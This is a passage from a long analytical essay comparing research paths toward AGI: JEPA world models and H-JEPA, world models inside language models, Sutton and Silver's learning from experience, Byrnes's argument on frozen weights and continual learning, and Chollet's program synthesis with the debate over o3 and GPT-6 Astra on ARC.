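Zholus and colleagues warn that the results aren't directly comparable, because RoboJEPA received a photograph of the goal and the π models received written instructions. The π models were trained on a dataset in which the word "lift" is rare, so π0.5's zero may come from a failure to interpret the instruction. Using a photograph avoids this problem, but someone has to produce it, and for these tests the researchers did so by first moving the arm and the object into place.

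RoboJEPA's 27% at picking up and placing is also well below V-JEPA 2's 80% and 65%. The setups differ in many ways, most obviously in that RoboJEPA got one photograph of the final result and no intermediate ones. That suggests that the three photographs given to V-JEPA 2 supplied much of its plan.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is working on a system that finds its own intermediate goals. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stack several JEPAs. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below and uses a more abstract representation. The top level makes a rough plan, and the first state it predicts becomes the goal for the next level down. The lowest level chooses the movements. This shortens the chain of predictions at every level, which directly addresses compounding errors.

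In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, using three levels raised success from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning. The higher levels retained the robot's position but not the pose of its legs, although nobody had specified which mattered. Leg positions change too fast to predict far ahead, so leaving them out reduces the error. This is the kind of abstraction LeCun had hoped for. The abstraction didn't appear in the manipulation tasks, where nothing changes much faster than anything else, and in one of those tasks adding a third level made the results worse. Zhang and colleagues have tried the method on recordings of real robots but have not yet used it to control one.

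RoboJEPA also shows that LeCun's approach still needs data. Its curve suggests that the models are already close to the lowest error they can reach with their current data and training. Robot recordings are scarce, and only about 6,700 of RoboJEPA's 15,000 hours are distinct hours of robot activity with recorded actions. Transformer reports that start-ups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with forehead-mounted cameras.

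### World models inside language models

The success of JEPA doesn't show that language models lack world models. Predicting text about the world is easier for a network with some model of the world, so training might produce one without anyone designing it.

The standard evidence for this is the Othello model, which learned to represent the board from lists of moves alone. Researchers usually look for such a representation by training a probe, a small separate network that reads the model's activity and predicts the piece on each square. A probe that succeeds on new games shows that the model contains this information, but not that the model uses it, since a network can carry information that has no effect on its output. According to Transformer, the Othello model did use this representation to play.

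The standard evidence on the other side is the New York experiment, in which a model gave good driving directions even though its map of the city was incoherent. The same thing could happen in the building with room 312, where there are two ways to reach the east stairs. A visitor with a floor plan knows that the same corridors lie ahead whichever way she came. A model that has learned common sequences of turns might treat the stairs as two different places and still predict the next turn correctly on nearly every recorded route. The mistake would become apparent only when somebody closed a corridor and the model had to find another way.

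These results may be compatible. The legal moves in Othello depend on the pieces on many squares, so it is hard to predict moves well without keeping track of the board. A model predicting routes through a city can rely much more on familiar sequences of turns. Perhaps predicting tokens produces a good world model only when the task offers no easier way to succeed. If so, a large language model would have accurate models of some things and bad models of others, and we couldn't tell which from its answers to ordinary questions. This is only a guess from two experiments, both with models trained on a single kind of data, but later results fit it. Language models and vision models represent broadly the same things as similar, but differ in the details. GPT-6 Astra worked out the mechanics of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games and wrote them down as rules.

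Astra's rules are evidence against LeCun's claim that language-model agents can't predict the consequences of their actions. A model that writes down its predictions can check and correct them, so its world model doesn't have to be stored entirely in its weights. Still, a kitchen is much harder to predict than a game with a few exact rules. LeCun points out that no robot can clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher, and neither the JEPA planners nor the π models came close to that in these tests.

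### Simulators built from the same technology

Some companies are building world models with the technology behind language models. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a photorealistic environment that responds to actions. Transformer reports that AI agents can stay in these environments for only a few minutes and do little more than walk and jump. It also quotes World Labs, the start-up founded by Fei-Fei Li, which criticizes Genie 3 and a similar World Labs model for showing "what a viewer would see, not what is".

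In September 2026, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced a transformer intended to do better. It takes in text, images, video and 3D scenes together and uses diffusion to generate what comes next. It can produce a minute of high-resolution video and rebuild a real place in 3D from one or more photographs. World Labs says the model improves with more training compute and expects this to continue. So far these are the company's own claims, and they mostly concern geometry and appearance. A model can keep a room consistent as the camera moves and still wrongly predict what happens when a robot knocks over a glass. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model start-up Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", which would put them well before the stage at which language models became widely useful.

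### A separate path or a component

The results that favour a separate path are mostly about control. JEPA planners chose robot actions far more quickly than a video generator could, and they learned from fairly little robot data without rewards. The planner in H-JEPA's maze experiment also found a useful abstraction on its own. Nobody has shown a language model doing these things with as little compute and data. If AGI must include physical skills, as Hassabis would require, these results matter a lot.

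The case for world models is weaker if AGI means cognitive work. AMI Labs hopes world models will eventually simulate cause and effect in other areas, so a system could plan a product launch much as H-JEPA plans a route. The evidence so far comes from recognising actions in video, moving objects and navigating simulated mazes. No JEPA has written a proof or repaired a program, and nobody knows what vector would represent the goal of a successful launch.

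JEPA has also proved easy to combine with language models. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder, which had learned without any text, to a language model. The combined model achieved the best results among models of about 8 billion parameters on several video question-answering tests. They also suggest connecting their planner to a language model, since people would rather tell a robot what to do than show it a photograph. In December 2025, LeCun and his colleagues introduced VL-JEPA, a small model for images and language. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that it was said to match slightly larger conventional models with almost three times fewer decoding operations.

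This is better evidence for absorption than for replacement. A language model could break the instruction into steps, and a JEPA could work out the movements. LeCun might reply that the world model would do the real thinking and the language model would only translate. That could be true of a kitchen robot, but it is hard to believe of a system that proves theorems.

LeCun has sometimes been less absolute than his reputation suggests. In June 2026 he said that building better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", as Observer reported. He also said that AMI Labs' applications, in areas such as industrial control and robotics, would not arrive the next year. At Brown he had predicted that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. On that timetable, language model developers have several years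 to adopt whatever works in JEPA.

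## The case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton and David Silver agree with LeCun that a machine should learn what its actions lead to, but they want it to learn this mainly by acting, whereas V-JEPA 2 was trained mostly on recorded video. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes agents that learn from the results of their actions for as long as they run. Silver and Sutton expect such agents to produce far more data than the human data used to train today's systems.

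Sutton also makes a separate claim, that language models are the wrong place to start. Someone could accept everything he says about learning from experience and still start with a language model, as the developers of reasoning models do.

### A stream of actions and consequences

A language model typically works in short episodes. A user asks something, the model answers, and little or nothing carries over to the next conversation. Silver and Sutton want an agent to have one stream of experience that lasts for months or years. One of their examples is a health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices. It might suggest an earlier bedtime, then track whether the user sleeps better over the following weeks.

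In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton lists four parts of an agent that learns from experience. A policy chooses actions, and a value function estimates how well things are going. A perception component works out the current situation. A transition model, or world model, predicts what each action would lead to. The agent learns the transition model from everything it observes, not just from rewards.

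The value function is Sutton's answer to rewards that are years away. The founder of a start-up might wait ten years for a payoff. Suppose the value function puts the chance of success at 0.20, and winning the first big customer raises it to 0.26. In the temporal difference formula, with no reward yet and γ close to 1, the correction is about +0.06, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever won the customer. This works only if the estimates are reasonably good, and an agent can't live through thousands of start-ups to improve them, so it has to generalise from other situations. Sutton says that no current method, including RL, is good at that.

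Most work has no automatic checker, so Silver and Sutton propose measuring its consequences. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will turn out, while the people who eat it can report whether they liked it. Silver and Sutton call a signal like the eaters' report a grounded reward, and their other examples include exam results, profit and energy use. A neural network would combine such signals to suit each user's goal and adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction.

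Grounded rewards would let agents learn many more jobs, but some of these rewards arrive slowly. If the health assistant needs three months to see a result, each user provides four results a year. AlphaGo Zero's first run used 4.9 million games, and even with a million users, the assistant would need more than a year to collect that many results, which would come from a million different bodies. Silver and Sutton also mention this delay, but they see it as a possible safety benefit because it might slow self-improvement.

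### What human data leaves out

Their main objection to imitation is that it limits a model to what people already know. A model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their beliefs against the world. Human ratings impose a similar limit, because a model can't learn a better strategy from raters who don't recognise it as better.

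Sutton's more basic objection in the interview is that language models have no goal. In RL the right action is the one that brings reward, but in pretraining the target is whatever a person happened to write, so nothing makes one answer right and another wrong. He says these models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

Patel replied that models that win gold medals in mathematics do seem to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton largely accepted this for mathematics, which he compared to planning, but said an agent has to learn about the physical world from the consequences of its actions.

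Sutton's claim about prediction seems too strong, because text records the consequences of many actions. A program's output follows the command that produced it, and a laboratory notebook records what happened after the chemist added the acid. A network that predicts such text learns something about what happens, even though somebody else chose the experiment. Sutton is more convincing when he says that a released model doesn't change when something unexpected happens. Patel pointed out that a model can detect a mistake and change its approach while working on a problem, but that adjustment lasts only as long as the context does.

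### The Bitter Lesson on both sides

The Bitter Lesson, from Sutton's 2019 essay, is now foundational in reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Supporters of scaling also cite it, because they see pretraining as the only method found so far that turns huge amounts of computation into general knowledge of the world. Sutton told Patel that language models are in some ways a classic case of the lesson. But language models also build in a lot of human knowledge, so he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the lesson.

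The two sides count different things as built-in knowledge. One side counts handwritten rules, like those programmers once wrote for chess. Nobody writes a language model's rules by hand, so by that standard it is a general method. Sutton asks whether a method keeps improving once people have no more data to give it. Pretraining does not meet that standard unless RL takes over as the source of data.

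Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then add learning from experience. Sutton replied that this isn't a bad idea in principle, but that it has always turned out badly in practice because people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero fits this pattern, since it became stronger than AlphaGo after DeepMind dropped the human games. However, a program can get unlimited, perfectly scored experience in Go, which is true of few other activities. Later in the interview, Sutton called the Bitter Lesson an observation about 70 years of history that needn't hold for the next 70.

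### Pretraining as a head start

Patel argues for starting with a language model because it gets some answers right, which gives RL something to reinforce. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, with 50 possible moves at each step and only one that works. A learner that picks at random succeeds once in 50¹⁰ attempts, or about once in 10¹⁷, so it would almost certainly never earn a reward to learn from. If pretraining has raised the chance of the right move at each step to one half, the learner succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

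AlphaZero avoided this problem even though it started from random play, because when two equally weak players meet, one of them often wins. Most tasks have no such opponent. AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton present as an early sign of the new era, started as a pretrained language model that had imitated human proofs, and then generated about a hundred million of its own. This supports their claim that experience can take a system beyond its human data, but it also supports Patel's view of where training should begin.

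Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thinks they learn partly by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and safely prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial-and-error learning, which people share with squirrels. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. This claim is hard to accept if the goal is an AI that can do cognitive work, because squirrels do very little cognitive work. Squirrels also don't start from scratch, because evolution has shaped their brains, and pretraining may be a crude substitute for evolution.

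Silver is now testing the purer version of the idea at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company he founded (Fortune, *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup*, 2026). He aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). Huang and Lin, two of his investors at Sequoia, describe the approach in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, has also invested. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company was worth $5 billion by September 2026.

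These are aims rather than results, and they are stricter than those in the 2025 paper, which allowed an agent to use a language model when planning. Huang and Lin also say that the agent will learn in a world built to teach it. Silver and Sutton had written that earlier RL systems mastered simulations but never went on to solve open-ended problems in the real world. The company will have to explain why its simulated world is different. An agent that learned there and then did useful work outside it would be one good demonstration.

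### Learning to drive

Pretraining also complicates comparisons of sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from a given amount of data. A teenager who practices driving for about fifty hours, at an average of 30 miles an hour, covers about 1,500 miles. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles, about 133,000 times as many.

But the teenager had already spent 16 years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. Waymo's miles, at the same average speed, come to 6.7 million hours, so the ratio falls to about 70. Neither figure is a proper measure of the experience needed to learn to drive, because much of a childhood has nothing to do with driving, and Waymo's total includes miles that the cars drove after they could already drive well. Waymo's total also leaves out simulated driving and the engineers'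 work.

The comparison also assumes that both learners reach the same standard. A danger that occurs once in a million miles will almost certainly not come up during a teenager's lessons, but Waymo's fleet will have encountered it about 200 times. A company can also copy what one car learns to all the others, but each new teenager has to learn from scratch. Sutton thinks such copying would save more than learning from people does.

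Supporters of pretraining claim that it gives language models the kind of head start that childhood gives a new driver. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, says that a model can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its context about as efficiently as a person. But the model loses the pattern once the context is gone. Sutton thinks this matters because the world is too big for anyone to teach a machine everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn what a particular client likes and how the office works, and even a lot of other people's experience won't help much with that.

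### Byrnes's argument about frozen weights

In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitating continual learners can't give a model the ability to learn continually.

Byrnes begins with systems that clearly learn continually, such as AlphaZero and the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned Atari games by trial and error. Each has a procedure for choosing the next action and another for permanently changing its weights. They start from random weights and keep improving without an expert to copy. He thinks a person who spends 20 years in a new career learns in a broadly similar way. He considers this different from keeping track of information, as someone does when only their notes improve.

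Suppose a transformer learns to imitate a deep Q-network from a recording of the network's first million steps playing Breakout. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it keep playing by making whatever move it predicts the Q-network would make next. Byrnes thinks that Solomonoff induction would keep improving over the next ten million moves and find strategies that the recording never showed, but that a transformer would not.

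| | Solomonoff induction | Transformer with frozen weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it can represent | Every computable procedure, including the Q-network's way of learning | Whatever a trained transformer can compute without changing its weights |
| What it becomes with unlimited recordings | The Q-network's learning algorithm itself | The closest match among such transformers |
| What happens when it plays on | It keeps improving | Byrnes expects it to stop improving |

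The frozen transformer would have to reproduce what the Q-network does through millions of weight changes, using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading its context. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out. A system that does so is running a learning algorithm, not just imitating one.

He thinks the same is true of people. A language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. It can't imitate how Joe's mind changes during that month, or at least not well enough to imitate someone who spends years building a new field.

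Byrnes imagines an experiment, which nobody has run, in which a language model is trained on text without any linear algebra and then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it would fail on hard questions that go beyond the books, because it can't understand eigenvectors before it understands matrix multiplication, and a transformer can take only as many steps in a row as it has layers before it must produce a token. A student, by contrast, can understand a page in the fifth week that meant nothing to her in the first, because her brain has changed.

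The model can write down what it works out and read it back. With 100 layers, 10,000 written tokens allow up to a million sequential steps. But each token, chosen from 100,000 possibilities, carries at most about 17 bits, and the first layer has to start again from the text for each new token. Byrnes therefore expects the model to find its own notes as unintelligible as the textbooks.

That may be too pessimistic. Good notes can explain a hard idea through easier ones that the model already has, and RL could reward the model for writing such notes. Current models aren't good at this, and it's unclear how much better they could get.

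Some researchers say they have already trained transformers to learn in context from recordings of other learners. Byrnes suspects that these models copied the recorded learners' strategies rather than their way of learning. An easy test is to train a transformer on only the early part of a learner's progress and see whether it goes on to beat the best score in that recording.

Byrnes doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also doesn't rule out a system that regularly retrains a language model on its own experience. He would call that continual learning, though he doubts it would produce new concepts.

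### Notes, long contexts and new releases

One objection is that reasoning models do more than imitate, because RL with verifiable rewards reinforces solutions that nobody demonstrated. Byrnes answers that developers still freeze the weights on release, whatever the training method. RL therefore addresses Sutton's complaint about goals more than it addresses Byrnes's complaint that models stop learning after release.

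A more practical objection is that most jobs may not need lasting changes to the weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, another online essay, proposes that after each task a model keep short memories, such as "this company prefers German", permanently in its context and write longer documentation to files it can search. Suppose the context holds a million tokens, the current task needs half of them, and the model adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each of ten tasks a day. The memories would fill the remaining 500,000 tokens in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which would inherit the notes and compress them.

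The essay also sketches how to train this skill. One copy of the model would do a task and write notes, other copies would use the notes on further tasks, and RL would reward good results and penalise long notes. The proposal is untested, but it doesn't require a new kind of network.

Such notes could cover much of what a new employee learns in the first few months. They won't help as much if the job requires concepts that the model lacks, and the essay accepts that real gains in intelligence would come only with each new model. It adds that if the gap between releases shrank from 50 days to an hour, this would amount to continual learning. A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* similarly argues that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it doesn't.

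Whether AGI needs more than good notes depends on how we define AGI. Good notes might be enough for OpenAI's standard of "most economically valuable work", but that is less plausible for Hassabis's standard of inventing general relativity.

Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining work will be. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects a major change in the algorithms but thinks the field is only "three or four or five" big papers away. The Decoder reports that Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models before leaving to found a company, considers continual learning one of the last missing pieces.

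### Experiments that update the weights

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network learned before. Even a network with two weights can show it. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the network has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0), using the weights (1, 0). It must now learn to output 0 for the input (1, 1). Ordinary training lowers both weights equally and stops at (0.5, −0.5), which gives the correct output for the new input but changes the output for the old one from 1 to 0.5. The weights (1, −1) would give the correct output for both, so the network had enough capacity. It lost the old output because the new training didn't include the old example.

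Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones. They can also freeze the main network and train a small set of added weights, a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In February 2026, Sakana AI described a way to generate these weights from a document almost instantly, without the usual training run. Transformer notes that LoRA works for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

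Titans, a design from Google Research, adds a small memory network that keeps changing while the model is in use. The model turns each piece of its input into a key k and a value v, and the memory M learns to return the value when it receives the key. Leaving out a momentum term, its update is

M ← (1 − α)M − θ∇‖M(k) − v‖²

The expression inside the bars measures the memory's error, so surprising input changes the memory most. The size of each change depends on θ, and α controls how fast old memories fade. If M is a single weight that starts at 0, with k = 1, v = 1, θ = 0.25 and no fading, M moves to 0.5 after one exposure and 0.75 after two. Ordinary training before release sets what the model stores and how quickly it forgets.

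The largest version of Titans had 760 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. After extra training for a test that scatters facts through a long text, it answered more than 90% of questions correctly when the text was a million tokens long, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* The retention is impressive, but the test mostly measures whether the model can keep track of information, which Byrnes distinguishes from building new knowledge.

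In 2025, the same researchers extended this work with Hope, a design in which different blocks of the network update at different speeds. Fast blocks absorb new material, and slow blocks preserve what the model has already learned. In the experiment closest to a released product, the researchers replaced blocks in a version of Meta's Llama 3 with about 8 billion parameters and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. They then had models learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, learning the second language caused catastrophic forgetting of the first. With three speeds of memory, the model scored almost as well as it had when it learned one language alone.

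This comes closer to what Byrnes has in mind, since a language is a system of connected rules. But Llama already knew other languages and what translation is, and learning two more falls far short of founding a new science. Hope also trails standard transformers at recalling facts from short texts. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method is "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still chose and packaged the model's training data, and the tests didn't measure whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, said his results might be enough for continual learning but that he doubted it.

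Even a working method would be expensive to offer to millions of people. Companies keep costs down by running many users' requests through the same weights, but Hope could change almost all of its weights for each user. Safety testing is also a problem. The computer scientist Yejin Choi points out that earlier results may no longer hold once a model starts changing. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore predicts that the first uses will be updates that a company computes offline and shares among many users. Developers could then test each update before releasing it, much as they test new models now.

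## The case for program synthesis and explicit symbols

Sutton and Silver want machines to collect far more experience, while François Chollet is more interested in how little they need. He thinks a machine learns efficiently when it turns a few examples into a program, and that language models can't do this through pretraining alone. Gary Marcus and Yuan Cao also want AI to work with explicit symbols, though for other reasons. Chollet, Marcus and Cao would all keep neural networks in the system, so this path is also a form of convergence. They disagree with supporters of scaling about whether researchers have to design the symbolic part or a language model will supply it.

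### Skill and intelligence

Chollet set out his theory in a 2024 talk with Mike Knoop, his fellow co-founder of ARC Prize, published as *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*. He compares skill to a road network and intelligence to a road-building company, which can extend the network to new places as needed. A system can therefore have many skills and little intelligence, since a big enough lookup table would answer any question its makers had foreseen. Chollet measures intelligence by how little information a system needs to learn a new skill.

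He describes a language model as a database of small programs, each of which turns some kind of input into a suitable output. A prompt retrieves one or more of them. The model has too few parameters to store every program separately, so the programs share parts, which lets the model generalise a little. This would explain scaling laws, because a bigger model with more data stores more programs and so scores higher on any test whose skills it can memorise in advance.

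One of Chollet's examples is the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said in 2024 that language models could decode it for shifts that are common online but failed with unusual ones, so they seemed to have learned specific cases instead of the rule.

Chollet explains such failures by distinguishing two kinds of abstraction. Value-centric abstraction groups things by how close they are on a continuous scale, as when somebody recognises a letter in unfamiliar handwriting. Program-centric abstraction matches things that have exactly the same structure, even if they look different. For example, a text with each letter shifted 3 places along the alphabet looks nothing like the same text shifted by 17, but one short program can decode both if the shift is a variable. He thinks neural networks are very good at the first kind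 and badly suited to the second, and that all thinking combines the two.

The cipher example is dated, because a model that can run code only has to write that short program. This could count against Chollet, because the model gets the right answer, or for him, because it does so by building a program.

### Building a program from examples

A program synthesiser needs a small language of operations, a way to generate programs in it, and some examples to check them against. Most methods share these parts, so *Extended Paper* (2025) introduces Herb.jl, a software library that lets researchers reuse and swap them.

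Suppose the language has ten operations on lists of numbers, including "sort", "reverse" and "double every number". The user gives two examples:

- [5, 7] becomes [14, 10]
- [3, 1, 2] becomes [6, 4, 2]

The synthesiser tries the 10 one-step programs, then the 100 two-step programs, then the 1,000 three-step ones. "Reverse, double" gets the first example right but turns [3, 1, 2] into [4, 2, 6], so the synthesiser discards it. "Sort, reverse, double" fits both examples. It also works on a list of a thousand numbers, although neither example had more than three.

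Two examples were enough here, which is why the method attracts Chollet. The drawback is the size of the search. With ten operations to choose from at each of six steps, there are 10⁶, or a million, possible programs. Suppose only one is right, and a neural network trained on earlier tasks suggests each operation, picking the right one half the time. A whole attempt is then right with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1/64, so the system finds the program after 64 samples on average.

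| Steps | Possible programs | Average samples with the guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 64 |
| 12 | 10¹² | 4,096 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 1,000,000 |

The guide greatly reduces the computation needed, but that computation still grows exponentially, doubling with each step instead of growing tenfold. Something similar happened when Ryan Greenblatt used GPT-4o on ARC puzzles, in which the solver must find the rule that links a few pairs of grids. He had the model write 2,048 programs for each puzzle, and Knoop and Chollet note that his accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of programs. Knoop estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle.

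A learned guide is also weakest on new kinds of problem, which are the ones Chollet cares about. A new task may need an operation that rarely appeared in that position in the network's training data. If the network gives that operation a 1% chance and each of the other five a 50% chance, the average number of samples needed to find the program rises from 64 to 3,200.

Another way to reduce the search is to make the programs shorter. Suppose the system has solved related tasks and stored two useful three-step pieces as single operations. The same program now takes two steps in a language of 12 operations, so there are only 144 candidates, even without a guide. However, every stored piece makes the language bigger. If the system had stored 100 useless pieces instead, a six-step search would cover about 1.8 trillion programs rather than a million. The system therefore has to learn which pieces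 are worth keeping.

### Neural networks and search together

Chollet wants to combine both methods because of this arithmetic. A chess player calculates a few moves ahead, but only for the handful of moves that look promising. Chollet wants a neural network to pick out the promising options in a search through programs, as AlphaGo's policy network already did in a search through moves. He calls program search an entirely separate branch of computer science that has to merge with machine learning to produce general AI.

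Networks can also turn a picture into objects that a program can handle. Chaudhuri (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, surveys a research area built on combining neural networks with symbolic programs. The programs use symbolic operations, often alongside neural components, and researchers find them by combining symbolic search with the gradient-based training used for neural networks.

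Chollet's proposed system would work rather like a programmer, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. Neural networks would extract reusable pieces from large datasets and store them in a library. To solve a new problem, the system would use its networks to identify likely pieces and a search to assemble them into a program. It would add anything useful it discovered to the library.

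His company, Ndea, wants to build this and use it to speed up science. Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of one of his interviews, says Ndea treats program synthesis as a new branch of machine learning whose models should come closer to optimal than those of deep learning. That sounds more like a replacement for current methods than the merger he described in 2024. Both accounts describe what Ndea hopes to do without giving a result by which to judge it. A good result would be a system that learns an unfamiliar subject from far less data than a language model needs and gets faster as its library grows. If careful attempts kept producing libraries that helped only with tasks like earlier ones, that would count heavily against his plan.

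### The dispute over o3

In October 2024 Chollet said that language models could not adapt to even slight novelty, and he attributed this to deep learning as a whole. Two months later OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC puzzles, which he had designed to test this kind of adaptation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* acknowledged that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. It also noted that OpenAI had trained this o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, so some of its success may have come from practice with the format. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version.

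Chollet explained the result in a way that preserved his theory. He suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought, each of which acts as a program written in ordinary language. In his account, the base language model guides the search, and another model presumably scores the chains. If so, o3 was an example of the program search guided by deep learning that he had been recommending.

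He saw two important differences between o3 and his own design. A computer can test a symbolic program by running it on the examples, but a model has to evaluate a chain of thought, and its evaluation may be wrong on unfamiliar problems. He also thought that o3 depended on human-written reasoning, whereas AlphaZero had learned by itself. He said all this was speculation, since OpenAI had not explained how o3 works.

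Others thought there was no such search. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, who called o1 "just an LLM trained with RL" and said that o3 came from scaling up RL further. Nathan Lambert thought each model might be a single language model producing one token after another. Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind called the combination of search and current RL a dead end. He saw the beauty of language models' reasoning in how they generate their thoughts directly, without a search procedure.

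McAleese was better placed than Chollet to know how OpenAI built o3, and DeepSeek-R1 soon showed that RL on checkable problems can produce a model that tries ideas and abandons the bad ones. So McAleese's account of the engineering is probably right, at least about training. OpenAI could still have generated many answers for each puzzle and selected among them. If that selection produced most of the score, Chollet's account would be more plausible.

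Even a single chain of thought can contain a search, as in the factoring example from the discussion of reasoning models. But if Chollet's theory counts any trying and rejecting as program synthesis, it is much harder to refute. The theory would then need to rule something out, most naturally a model that solves really unfamiliar problems in one pass, without writing out its reasoning or making several attempts.

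GPT-6 Astra is almost such a case, since it did very well on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games even with its reasoning effort set to "none". But each game takes many moves, and the setup used for this result preserved the model's earlier work from one move to the next, so the model could have tried and rejected ideas during the game.

### Chollet and Marcus after GPT-6 Astra

Chollet has changed his forecast but not his theory. After Astra's results in September 2026, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his estimate for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He also reviewed ARC Prize's analysis of the model before publication. ARC Prize says in the analysis that it had expected AI to need many more actions than people to work out a new game. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human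 player on 96% of levels.

That result bears on Chollet's definition of intelligence because the number of actions measures how much experience of a game the model needed. That number leaves out what Astra had learned before the game began, and the comparison between a teenage driver and Waymo has the same problem. Knoop was more reserved about the larger question, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes him as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

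Marcus has campaigned for nearly a decade for neurosymbolic systems with explicit world models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates such models. His argument could also apply to any language model that calls a calculator or runs its own code. A code interpreter is entirely symbolic, and a neural network that relies on one is, by the usual definition, part of a neurosymbolic system.

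Astra supports the claim that symbols are useful, but it gives much less support to the claim that engineers have to build them in. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Astra's shorthand for game rules came from its training, and Marcus himself complains that little is known about how the system works.

His claim would be weaker if Astra did just as well without explicit symbols. ARC Prize's two main tests partly check this. In the standard test, Astra carried forward only the notes it had chosen to keep, and apparently had no way to run code. It scored 62.7%, so running code wasn't essential. When the software also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves, the score rose to 99.9%, so the visible notes lacked some of what Astra needed. Outsiders can't see whether the hidden reasoning is symbolic too. A better experiment would prevent the model from writing any shorthand while giving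 it the same amount of computation.

For Marcus the key question is how robust the ability is. He suspects that Astra works best where a program can check the answers and will have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that by 6 September he thought it might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. Three days earlier he had known of no AI that had met any. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus had already helped write a less demanding definition. This objection to the label is fair, but it doesn't affect his question about robustness.

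### Cao on new concepts

Yuan Cao thinks a language model with frozen weights can't add to its concepts the way a human mind can. He told Transformer that the human mind keeps updating a graph of concepts, which may be how our ancestors arrived at ideas such as number and entropy.

The conclusion doesn't follow from fixed weights alone. A Python interpreter is also fixed, yet people use it to run programs that define things its designers never thought of. The new definitions are stored in files, and a language model can write files too. It is harder to say whether a frozen model could make good use of definitions unlike anything in its training, and Steven Byrnes's doubts about notes apply here.

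Cao also has to say when a combination of old ideas counts as a new concept. For example, a prime number is a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. This definition uses only older ideas, yet most people would call "prime" a concept in its own right.

Researchers could test this with a version of Byrnes's imagined experiment. They would train a model on text with every trace of the concept of entropy removed, freeze its weights, and give it problems about heat and engines. If the model introduced an equivalent concept and used it to solve further problems, Cao would be wrong. Removing every trace would be very hard, though, because the idea turns up in so many subjects. Astra's shorthand doesn't settle the matter, because the notation was new but recorded familiar things such as lengths, positions and rotations.

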